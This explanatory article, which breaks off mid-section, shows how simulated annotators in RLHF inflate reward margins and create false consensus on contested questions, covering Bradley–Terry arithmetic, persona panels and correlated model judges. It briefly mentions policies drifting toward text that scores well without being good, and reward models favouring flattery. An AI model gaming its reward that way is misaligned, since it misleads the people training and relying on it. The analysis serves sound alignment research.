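# Reward models that mistake a simulator's certainty for human agreement

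## Preference comparisons, reward models and simulated annotators

Developers of chatbots and similar assistants first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to give answers that people find helpful and acceptable. Much of this later training uses comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score, and then use the scores to train the language model further. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

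Language models now make many preference comparisons in place of people. A model used this way is a simulated annotator, and each of its verdicts is a synthetic comparison. The substitution causes little trouble when one response is plainly better. It is harder to justify on a contested question, where people disagree because their values or situations differ, not because some of them are mistaken. A simulated annotator may choose the same side of such a question nearly every time, and a reward model fit to those choices in the usual way will score the responses as if almost everybody agreed. The difference between the scores of two responses is the reward margin. A margin that implies near-unanimity when opinion is close to evenly split is a false consensus.

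### How comparisons become scores

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on high-quality examples, then prompt it for pairs of responses and ask human labelers to choose between them. For the prompt "Please suggest a drink", one response might suggest coffee and the other tea. The developers record the chosen response as the winner and the other as the loser, fit a reward model to these comparisons, and use its scores to train the language model.

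The records themselves contain no scores. To get from winners and losers to numbers, developers usually rely on a model of paired comparison that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. The logistic function on the right turns their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. As A's score rises further above B's, the probability approaches 100% without reaching it.

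The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 3 on one prompt is not comparable with a score of 3 on another. It also makes odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, the odds of A beating C must be 6 to 1.

Training a reward model minimizes the average of −log P(winner beats loser), which makes the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 60 choose A. If the model's scores imply that A wins with probability p, the average loss is −(0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = 0.6. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted probability therefore approaches the win rate in the training data, however the verdicts were produced.

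Few real pairs get 100 votes. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to train automated judges, found that most existing datasets have too few ratings per item to estimate a probability reliably. A reward model usually has to infer the win rate on one pair from single verdicts on many similar pairs.

In the last stage the language model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes responses and the reward model scores them. Training raises the probability of responses with high scores. Left to itself this process tends to overshoot, because the policy drifts toward text that scores well without being good, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. The quantity to maximize becomes:

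average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over the responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The larger the KL weight β, the more strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model to gain reward. Because training weighs reward against this penalty, the size of a reward margin matters as well as its sign.

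### Why language models supply many of the comparisons

Cost is the most obvious reason to use simulated annotators. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early test of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), estimated the price of one comparison between summaries of Reddit posts. A human annotator had to read about 304 words, which cost $0.67 at Google Cloud's rate of roughly 11 cents per 50 words. GPT-4 could label a comparison for $0.06. The estimate leaves out the cost of training human annotators, the premium for experts and the work of setting up the labeling model, and both prices date from 2023. But the gap is about tenfold, so a fair amount of correction would not close it.

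In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert identifies Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. The developers write a list of principles. A feedback model then receives a prompt, some of the principles, and two responses labeled (A) and (B), and its answer about which is better becomes the training label. The remaining steps, including fitting the reward model, are the same as with human labels.

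A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the change as a single substitution, in which an AI proxy for P(A beats B) replaces the human probability. The results it surveys suggest that RLAIF can match RLHF on summarization and dialogue. Neither task depends on values the way a political question does, so this parity is weak evidence about contested questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the source of the preferences, which trace back to a sample of people when the labels are human but to whatever did the labeling when they are AI-generated.

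Laboratories have confirmed in their own documents that they use the practice to train their main products. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it used reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback in the later training of Claude Opus 4.5. Its July 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5 still describes crowd workers who choose between responses, alongside training data generated by other models. Such disclosures show that laboratories use AI feedback, but reveal little about how much of the total feedback it makes up.

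According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that model, DeepSeek uses simple rules and test cases wherever it can check an answer mechanically. For other tasks, it dropped the conventional scalar reward model and the extensive human annotation that model relied on. Instead, the policy itself judges responses against written rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and answer at the same time, with only a small set of human annotations. Because this method isn't centered on a Bradley–Terry fit to human labels, the arithmetic of reward margins doesn't apply to it directly, but it still depends on one model's judgment.

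Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) survey the field in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* and find that Bradley–Terry models remain the default scalar reward models, while the most advanced training now relies on model judges. Their examples include Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose judge writes a rubric and ranks candidate answers through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. None of the laboratories they cite reported whether its judge's scores are calibrated, meaning whether responses that score 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for a company that builds a competing kind of judge, which gives them a reason to stress the omission. Their definition of calibration also fits mathematics better than politics, because a contested question has no correct answer to check against. The natural standard there is the proportion of people who would agree.

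### A question that divides people

In a small example of the problem, people rank three responses to the prompt "Should voting be compulsory?" FOR argues that it should be, AGAINST argues that it should not, and BOTH sets out the two sides. Of the people asked, 40% rank FOR first, BOTH second and AGAINST last, and another 40% rank them in the reverse order. The remaining 20% put BOTH first and split evenly on which of the other two comes second.

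BOTH beats FOR by 60 to 40, because everyone who favors AGAINST or BOTH prefers BOTH to FOR. It beats AGAINST by the same score. FOR and AGAINST tie at 50% each.

Suppose a simulated annotator judges the same pairs many times. It picks FOR over BOTH 98% of the time, BOTH over AGAINST 98% of the time, and FOR over AGAINST 99.96% of the time. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

| Comparison | People | Simulated annotator |
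|---|---|---|
| BOTH over FOR | 60% | 2% |
| BOTH over AGAINST | 60% | 98% |
| FOR over AGAINST | 50% | 99.96% |

The annotator's verdicts give the ranking FOR, BOTH, AGAINST, which 40% of the people hold. The annotator disagrees with the majority on the first comparison and agrees with it on the second. A test that counted only matches with the majority's choice would record the second as a success, although the annotator's 98% is far from the people's 60%. The third comparison has no majority to match.

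Both columns fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The annotator's odds of 49 to 1 for FOR over BOTH and 49 to 1 for BOTH over AGAINST multiply to 2,401 to 1 for FOR over AGAINST, which is 99.96%. The people's odds of 3 to 2 for BOTH over FOR and even odds between FOR and AGAINST give 3 to 2 for BOTH over AGAINST, as in the table. The large difference between the two sets of scores therefore does not come from a poor fit.

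### Agreement, certainty and too little data

A single figure such as 98% can stand for three different things. The first is the agreement share, which Li and colleagues define exactly as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from a stated population prefers one response to the other. In the example, the agreement share for BOTH over FOR is 60%, but it could be different in another country or age group. Opinion is divided outside politics too. Xiao and colleagues cite two early RLHF projects in which trained labelers working on ordinary requests disagreed on 37% and 23% of comparisons.

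Labeler certainty is how consistently or confidently a simulated annotator prefers one response. Researchers measure it by asking the model repeatedly and counting votes, by reading the probability it gives to the answer "A" versus "B", or by prompting it to state its confidence. These measures describe the model, and Li and colleagues point out that nobody has trained them to match the share of human annotators who agree, so there is no reason to expect that they will.

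Their own experiment supports this, though only with simulated voters. They asked Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, to judge 1,000 pairs, and compared its vote fractions with target shares. The targets came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which voted ten times on each pair under randomly drawn personas. The mean squared error was 0.125 with 10 votes per pair, a typical miss of about 35 percentage points, and 0.122 with 30 votes. Tripling the votes measured Gemma's own voting tendency more precisely but left it almost as far from the targets. The experiment shows a gap between one model's repeated votes and a varied simulated panel, and only suggests a similar gap with real people.

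Having little data creates another kind of uncertainty. If researchers ask m people and average their answers, the variance of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/m. For a true share of 60%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with 10 people and about 1.5 with 1,000. Asking more people reduces this uncertainty, but opinion stays divided 60 to 40.

The confusion is easy because the numbers can coincide. Suppose a poll of 100 people finds 60 who prefer BOTH to FOR. If every possible split was equally likely beforehand, the probability that most of the population prefers BOTH is now about 98%. An analyst could truthfully write "we are 98% sure that people prefer BOTH", which a careless reader could misread as "98% of people prefer BOTH". The simulated annotator's 98% on the same pair is neither the probability that most people prefer BOTH nor the share who do, and it favors FOR.

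The Bradley–Terry formula uses a single probability for each comparison, and the way developers collect labels determines what that probability measures. Collecting one verdict from each of many randomly chosen people gives an estimate of the agreement share, while collecting many verdicts from one model gives an estimate of labeler certainty. Ten thousand synthetic comparisons of FOR with BOTH would estimate the annotator's 98% to within a fraction of a percentage point, but would not show that 60% of people prefer BOTH.

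## How one model's judgment comes to look like unanimous votes

Developers can ask a simulated annotator for a single verdict, or measure its certainty by the probabilities it gives "A" and "B", its stated confidence, or a count of its repeated votes. They can also prompt the model to answer as a range of imagined people, or poll several models and keep only the pairs on which the models agree. Each method produces what looks like a vote or a vote share, and the Bradley–Terry fit treats it as one.

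### A single verdict

The cheapest method is to ask the annotator model once and record its choice, but this label doesn't show how close the decision was. Developers can remove the randomness by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model return its most probable answer every time. An annotator that leans 55% toward FOR then gives the same label as one that leans 98%. If an annotator has the same 55% lean on thousands of similar pairs, FOR wins nearly 100% of them in the training data.

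A single verdict can also depend on which response comes first. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose between two pieces of Python code that solved the same problem in different styles, such as with few comments or many. One small model, Qwen3-8B, looked very consistent, because its choice of code matched its choice between written descriptions of the two styles 90% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the two options, it never kept its earlier preference, which showed that it was choosing by position rather than style. Li and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B, when stating a confidence, favored the same response in both orders only about half the time.

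Showing each pair in both orders cancels the position effect but does not help a simulated annotator, usually called a model judge in this literature, recognize a pair that divides people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether a judge can do so. They used two datasets drawn mainly from real user requests: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs and four human annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. They counted a pair as divided if the annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. They then gave a judge a widely used evaluation prompt and counted how often it named a winner instead of a tie.

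| Human annotators | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref the judge named a winner as often when people were divided as when they agreed on one. It did so much less often when people agreed that the responses were about equally good, so it had some ability to recognize close pairs, but it didn't recognize divided ones. One likely reason is that a divided pair usually contains a real difference, such as one answer being longer, and the judge can always find something in that difference to prefer. The judge did slightly better on HelpSteer2, where it named a winner about seven points less often on divided pairs than on agreed ones, but that gap disappears on pairs where some annotators strongly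 preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

The test counts how often the judge names a winner. It doesn't check whether the judge would name the same one again, so it doesn't measure the labeler's certainty. Another limit is that much of the disagreement among annotators is about style. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified and 44% of those from HelpSteer2.

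When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a sensitive request and one that refused, the judge favored the complying response 68% of the time and the refusing one 18%. In a separate benchmark, WildBench, the researchers picked out the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. Of these, 21 involved this choice, and the benchmark's automated scoring rated the complying response higher in all 21. A reward model trained on such verdicts would be trained on what looks like a unanimous vote against refusing, although people disagree about when a model should refuse.

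Yet some evidence suggests that simulated annotators can express doubt when the task invites it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models and human annotators to compare a court's opinion with the dissent in the same case, and allowed a third answer meaning "unknown" or "hard to say". For most models, the most common disagreement with a human annotator was that the person picked a side and the model did not. The models also hesitated on the same dimensions as the annotators. But a standard preference dataset records only a winner and a loser, so it cannot record a "hard to say" answer.

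### Reading a probability from one model

A developer can look at the probabilities behind a verdict as well as the verdict itself. A language model gives a raw score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a function called the softmax converts the scores to probabilities. If the raw score for "A" is 3.9 higher than the score for "B", the model will answer "A" about 98% of the time. This is how often the annotator would answer "A" if asked the same question over and over, so one pass gives the number that repeated sampling only estimates. The number means something different if the annotator writes out its reasoning first, because the probability then depends on the argument it wrote. A figure near 100% may mean only that the verdict follows from that argument.

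A model asked to state its confidence generates a number as text, so the number reflects what the model tends to write after such a request. It could be a guess at how many people would agree or a conventional way of saying the model is fairly sure, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

Repeated sampling, which researchers call self-consistency, looks the most like a poll. The model reasons afresh in each run, and the method takes the fraction of runs that favor each response.

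Li and colleagues tried all of these methods on two small models without extra training and scored them by expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group the comparisons by predicted probability, measure the gap in each group between the average prediction and how often the response won, and average the gaps, so a perfect score is zero. Li and colleagues again used the panel of Gemini personas as the reference, not human voters.

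| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.118 | 0.185 |
| Stated confidence after written reasoning | 0.087 | 0.169 |
| Vote share over 10 draws | 0.140 | 0.217 |
| Vote share over 30 draws | 0.137 | 0.208 |
| Probabilities of "A" and "B" | 0.129 | 0.210 |

Counting votes had the largest error for Gemma, and for Qwen it was about as bad as reading the token probabilities. Stated confidence after written reasoning did best for both models, though it was still off by about 9 and 17 percentage points.

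Li and colleagues also tried a correction called temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number fitted on a separate set of examples. It cut the error of the token probabilities from 0.129 to 0.083 for Gemma and from 0.210 to 0.153 for Qwen, which suggests that the raw probabilities were too extreme. Dividing by two turns odds of 49 to 1 into 7 to 1, and 98% into 87.5%. But the correction never changes which side the annotator favors. In the compulsory-voting example, where the annotator picks FOR over BOTH 98% of the time and only 40% of people agree, it could bring the 98% down toward 50% but not below it. Fitting the divisor also requires examples where the true shares are already known.

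Graded ratings show a similar tendency toward extremes. Mokhova and colleagues had 73 software experts rate 2,944 pairs of code snippets on a six-point scale from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other, with three experts per pair. The researchers also had the five most consistent models rate the same pairs. Most of the models mainly used the ends of the scale, while the experts spread their ratings more evenly. GPT-5 was the exception. Its ratings had roughly the same overall distribution as the experts' but differed severely from them on individual pairs. A model can therefore produce a realistic amount of disagreement overall but on the wrong questions.

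*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that the company Gnani.AI trained on about 263,000 examples, most of them from its own Indian-language preference set. During training, the team drew several samples from the judge for each comparison, and in 78% of these groups every sample chose the same side. The judge was not necessarily overconfident, since many of the pairs may have had an obvious winner and training rewarded it for choosing the labeled side. But the labels for the Indian-language pairs came from Google's Gemini Flash. The company has not checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak those languages, so nobody knows how many of the unanimous groups would have divided human readers.

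### Why ten draws are not ten voters

Suppose researchers ask the simulated annotator in the voting example ten times whether FOR or BOTH is better. Each answer is FOR with probability 0.98, so all ten are FOR with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If they instead asked ten randomly chosen people from the population, 60% of whom prefer BOTH, the chance that all ten would agree is 0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and nearly all of those unanimous groups would favor BOTH. The simulated answers are repeated samples of one model's judgment, whereas the poll samples the preferences of ten different people.

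An analyst who sees ten draws out of ten for FOR can correctly conclude with 95% confidence that the annotator picks FOR at least 74% of the time. A hundred out of a hundred raises that floor to 97%. But if the analyst treats the ten draws as ten people, the same arithmetic gives 95% confidence that at least 74% of the population prefers FOR, when the true share is 40%. More draws make the mistake worse, because the analyst becomes more confident in the wrong number.

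Statisticians have a standard way to discount votes that are not independent. Suppose there are k votes, each with variance σ², and every pair of votes has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average of n independent votes would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the votes are uncorrelated, n equals k, and if they are perfectly correlated, n equals 1. Ten answers from one person with a settled opinion are perfectly correlated, so they count as one vote. Repeatedly asking a model that nearly always picks the same side gives nearly the same result. Even that one vote would be evidence about people only if the model were a random member of the population, and there is no reason to assume that it is.

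Some researchers defend comparing many draws from one model with the answers of many people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which gave models and people dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney, acknowledges the criticism that a single model cannot be expected to vary like a population. It replies that people query a deployed system repeatedly, so it is fair to ask whether the system's distribution of answers matches the human one. The same reply applies to preference data, where developers use one model's verdicts in place of many people's. The models did badly by this standard, because they were much more deterministic than people and tended to give a single recommendation even where people persistently disagreed. Some models also failed to express indecision in more than 75% of the responses where people did.

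Other studies of moral and legal judgment are consistent with this, but less direct. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) combined ten models' judgments about which of two people was morally better, given descriptions of their past actions, and then put ten of the comparisons to 25 human participants. Five of these compared a person with one very good and one bad act to a person with two moderately good acts. The models' combined ranking produced a winner each time, but the participants' agreement with it did not differ reliably from an even split. With only 25 participants, that is weak evidence that people were evenly split. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked models and people 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers often varied more or less than people's did, even when their typical answer was within the human range.

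### Panels of imagined people

When a model keeps giving the same answer, a researcher can prompt it to answer as different personas, such as a 34-year-old nurse in a small town or a retired engineer, and count the answers. The share of personas giving each answer depends on which personas the researcher chose and how strongly the model responds to the details in each.

Suppose half the population is older and half younger, and 65% of the older people and 55% of the younger ones prefer BOTH to FOR, so the overall share is 60%. A model that gives each persona the most common answer in its age group will answer BOTH every time, and the panel will be unanimous. Yet the difference between the groups accounts for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers, and the rest is disagreement within each group. If the shares were 80% and 40% instead, the same model would split the panel evenly,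 which is not far from the true 60%. A panel of this kind therefore shows division only when the groups its personas belong to lean in opposite directions.

Simulated respondents seem to behave somewhat like this. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that their answers reproduced the part of human responses that the persona's characteristics, especially personal values, could explain. The answers were highly predictable, as if the model were applying one consistent rule to a few cues, and they only weakly matched those of the real people behind the personas. They lacked the stable variation between people who share the same description.

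*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested how much detail a persona needs by comparing simulated answers to political questions with a human survey. On one question about environmental priorities, 68% of survey respondents chose the first option, compared with 100% of simulated answers when the model had no persona or one that specified only Korean citizenship. Adding demographic details lowered the simulated figure to 95%, and a full persona lowered it to 90%. On a second question, about the means of environmental policy, 54% of respondents chose the first option, compared with 18% of simulated answers with no persona and 43% with a full one.

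Detail helped, but a large gap remained. Across demographic groups, simulated and human shares differed by an average of 29 percentage points. On six of the eight questions, at least one simulated group was near 0% or 100% while the matching human group was far less one-sided, although the personas stayed fairly divided on some questions. The pattern of opinion across groups also differed from the survey. On the question about means, simulated people aged 60 and over gave the first option the least support of any age group, at 32%, while survey respondents of that age supported it slightly more than those aged 19 to 29.

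*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that persona prompts work better where people mostly agree than where opinions diverge. It suggests that the amount of human variation is one reason the method succeeds on some survey questions and fails on others, which would help explain why results vary so much between studies. If so, personas help least on the contested questions where developers most need them.

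The strongest counterexample is a study of product design, *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026). It collected 29 preference tests that organizations had run on a research platform, in which 2,073 participants chose between designs in 78 tasks, and used GPT-4.1 to simulate the participants. The study measured the spread of choices by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone chooses the same option and 1 when the options get equal shares. With two options, a 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 and a 98–2 split has 0.14. The simulated choices averaged 0.93 and the human ones 0.86, so the model overstated how divided people were. In a few tasks, though, people were evenly divided while the simulated choices did not vary at all.

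This result shows that simulated preferences can err toward too much disagreement as well as too little, but it depends on how the researchers collected the answers. The average entropy of 0.93 came from prompts that described the whole audience and had the model write answers for 20 participants at a time. When Kuric and colleagues instead simulated one participant per conversation, each with an individual persona, average entropy fell to 0.28, and the simulated distribution differed significantly from the human one in 91% of tasks, up from 44%. Changing the sampling temperature or removing the details from the audience description had little effect. The researchers suggest that a prompt describing a population leads the model to produce diverse answers, and a model writing 20 answers in a row can also vary each one based on the others.

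The group prompt did not make the model much better at predicting preferences, either. The most popular simulated choice matched the most popular human choice in only 53% of tasks, and in 65% with the newer GPT-5.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Synthetic preference data usually comes from one prompt per verdict, which is closer to the individual conversations than to the batches of 20. Asking for a whole population's answers at once might produce more varied labels, but the study gives little reason to expect them to vary on the questions where people disagree.

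### Keeping only the pairs on which models agree

Developers who distrust any one model often poll several and keep a comparison only if enough of them agree. This makes sense when there is a right answer and the models make different mistakes. But if three models each pick the same side of a contested question 98% of the time, independently of one another, they will be unanimous on about 94% of comparisons, and the filter will keep nearly all of them. Three people drawn at random from a population split 60 to 40 would be unanimous only 28% of the time.

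Models tend to make the same mistakes even where there is a right answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The main test used 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and took the majority label as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which by the formula above makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. At a correlation of 0.39, adding more judges could never bring the total above about 2.6. On the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have matched it 99.99% of the time.

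Other studies have found a similar loss, though they differ on what causes it. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling for online shopping, estimated that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across families, so a new prompt for the same model added little. The panel still did better than any single judge, which was not the case in Kohli's tests.

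Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that using frontier models from different companies added little independent evidence. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on a benchmark of response pairs with known winners, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. On a set of safety comparisons, which are closer to value judgments, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Of the panels they tested, a mix of frontier models and weaker open ones gave the most independent evidence, with 11 judges worth about 3.8 votes.

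These estimates all measure shared errors. A contested question has no correct answer, so the problem there is a shared lean. Even a panel of fully independent models would measure the models' average lean, which may not match the share of people who agree. Some evidence suggests that models agree with one another more than people do on moral questions. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found an agreement of 0.881 among its human annotators on ethical judgments and even higher agreement among the leading models, which matched the human majority about 88–89% of the time. Because the annotators agreed so often, most of the questions were probably not very contested, and the study provides little evidence of how models would behave on the ones that were.

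Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, checked a unanimity filter against human judgments. They were training a reward model to score grammar corrections. This is not a value question, but people can reasonably differ about how much a correction should rewrite a sentence. Three models from different companies compared pairs of corrections, and the researchers kept only the pairs with a 3–0 verdict. Four people then judged 50 of the kept pairs and 50 pairs discarded after a 2–1 verdict. The researchers counted a consensus when at least three of the four people agreed.

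The filter did select clearer cases. People reached a consensus on 62% of the kept pairs and 38% of the discarded ones. The models' choice matched that consensus in 24 of 31 kept pairs (77.4%) and 11 of 19 discarded pairs (57.9%). With so few pairs, the difference in match rates could easily be due to chance, but it is in the direction the researchers hoped for.

The human judges reached no consensus on 19 of the 50 pairs that the models had judged unanimously, and on another 7 they reached a consensus for the other response. All 26 would enter the training data with the same label as the 24 pairs where the human judges agreed with the models. The filter also throws out the 2–1 verdicts, which were the only sign in the models' votes that a comparison might be close.

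## How agreement rates become reward margins

The label share of a pair is the fraction of its recorded verdicts that favor A over B. It estimates either the agreement share or labeler certainty, depending on who gave the verdicts, but the step from label share to reward margin is the same in both cases.

### The margin is the log-odds of the label share

Let q be the label share for A over B, let m be the margin r(A) − r(B), and write p(m) for the win probability 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) that the margin implies. The average loss over the verdicts on this pair is

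L(m) = −q log p(m) − (1 − q) log(1 − p(m))

A slightly larger margin makes the verdicts for A more probable, which lowers the loss on each of them at a rate of 1 − p(m). It also makes the verdicts for B less probable, which raises the loss on each of those at a rate of p(m). Weighting the two rates by the label shares gives the slope of the loss:

−q(1 − p(m)) + (1 − q)p(m) = p(m) − q

The slope is negative while the implied probability is below q and positive once it is above, so the loss is lowest where the two are equal. Solving p(m) = q for the margin gives

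m = log(q / (1 − q))

This is the natural logarithm of the odds in the labels, or the log-odds. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) derives the same formula from a model in which every annotator has different tastes. There, q is the probability of preferring A, averaged over all annotators.

| Label share | Odds | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|
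| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 3 to 2 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | 3.89 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |
| 100% | all to none | no finite value |

The margin changes slowly near an even split and quickly near unanimity. Going from 50% to 60% agreement adds 0.41, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Simulated annotators are often nearly unanimous, so the margin depends largely on how often they depart from their usual answer, which is hard to measure because it happens rarely. In 100 draws, an annotator that picks one side 99% of the time will be unanimous about 37% of the time, and one that picks it 99.9% of the time will be unanimous about 90% of the time. A developer who sees 100 identical answers can't easily tell which annotator produced them, but their margins differ by 2.3.

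### When every label agrees

If all the verdicts favor A, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as the margin m grows. No finite margin minimizes it, so something else in training has to stop the margin from growing.

The same problem arises when statisticians rank players. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) gives the example of a player who has won all five games against an opponent. If p is the chance of winning one game, the probability of that record is proportional to p⁵. This is highest at p = 1, which requires an infinite difference in ability. The paper calls this estimate a faithful summary of the likelihood but rarely a satisfactory prediction.

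One way to keep the scores finite is to add fictitious games. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives each player two against an average opponent, one won and one lost. In a simpler version, a developer adds one invented verdict for each side of a pair. If n real verdicts all favor A, the margin is log(n + 1), which is 2.4 for 10 verdicts, 4.6 for 100 and 9.2 for 10,000. The margin still grows with the number of verdicts, even though they are unanimous in every case.

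Another remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds a small multiple of the squared scores to the loss. For a single unanimous pair, a penalty of 0.005m² gives a margin of about 3.4, and a penalty ten times weaker gives about 5.2. Stopping training early also limits the margin, because the slope of the loss shrinks roughly as e^(−m) and each further step adds less to the margin. But the margin then depends on when the developer stops.

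When every label for a pair of responses favors the same one, the reward margin depends on the number of labels and the developer's settings, so it doesn't measure how widely people agree. Simulated annotators can easily produce unanimous labels, because one that runs at a sampling temperature of zero gives 100% of its labels to the same response, however slight its preference.

### One number for quality and agreement

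Under the formula, a large margin means that the verdicts reliably go one way, though people often read it as "much better". Suppose a prompt asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, one response gives 100°C and the other 90°C, and 98% of people pick the correct one while the rest pick the other by mistake. The margin is 3.89. In the compulsory-voting example, the simulated annotator picks FOR over BOTH 98% of the time, so the margin is also 3.89, even though the boiling point is a settled fact and compulsory voting is a contested question of values.

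Reliable verdicts don't require strong preferences either. If two responses differ only by one typo, nearly everyone will pick the clean copy, though few would care much which one they got. That pair could also get a margin of 3.89, while a question that people feel strongly about but split 60 to 40 on gets 0.41.

The formula assumes that the model can set the margin of each pair separately. A real reward model is a neural network, so what it learns from one pair changes its scores on others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to this kind of training, points out that the model must also generalize to new responses and prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population.

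Dong and colleagues show that a network whose internal representation is the same for two pairs must give both the same margin, which can fit only the average of their label shares. Suppose half the training pairs offer a direct answer and a two-sided answer to a factual question, and 98% of people prefer the direct one. The other half offer the same choice on political questions, where only 40% prefer the direct answer. A network that represents only whether an answer is direct or two-sided will fit the average, 69%, and give the direct answer a margin of 0.80 everywhere. On the political questions, that margin favors the answer fewer people prefer, even though every label came from a person and was recorded correctly.

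Real networks do seem to learn some preferences that people do not share and apply them across prompts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to increase one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. They traced part of the problem to the training data, where preferred responses contained some of these features more often than rejected ones. They tested style, so their result is only indirect evidence about contested values. But a simulated annotator with a consistent lean gives the network a very regular pattern to learn, and a network that learns it will apply it to prompts the annotator never judged.

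### The voting example as margins

Both sets of labels in the compulsory-voting example fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so each margin is the log-odds of the corresponding label share. A negative margin means the second response scores higher.

| Comparison | Margin from human labels | Margin from synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|
| BOTH over FOR | 0.41 | −3.89 |
| BOTH over AGAINST | 0.41 | 3.89 |
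| FOR over AGAINST | 0 | 7.78 |

With human labels, BOTH scores 0.41 above FOR and AGAINST, which score the same. With synthetic labels, FOR scores 3.89 above BOTH and 7.78 above AGAINST. The false consensus is worst between FOR and AGAINST, because people split evenly between them but the synthetic margin implies that 2,401 out of 2,402 would choose FOR.

Both kinds of label put BOTH ahead of AGAINST, but the synthetic margin is more than nine times the human one.

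### Mixing human and synthetic comparisons

Developers often have some human comparisons and add synthetic ones to get more data. For FOR against BOTH, 40% of the human verdicts and 98% of the synthetic ones favor FOR. If a fraction s of the comparisons is synthetic, the label share for FOR is

0.40(1 − s) + 0.98s = 0.40 + 0.58s

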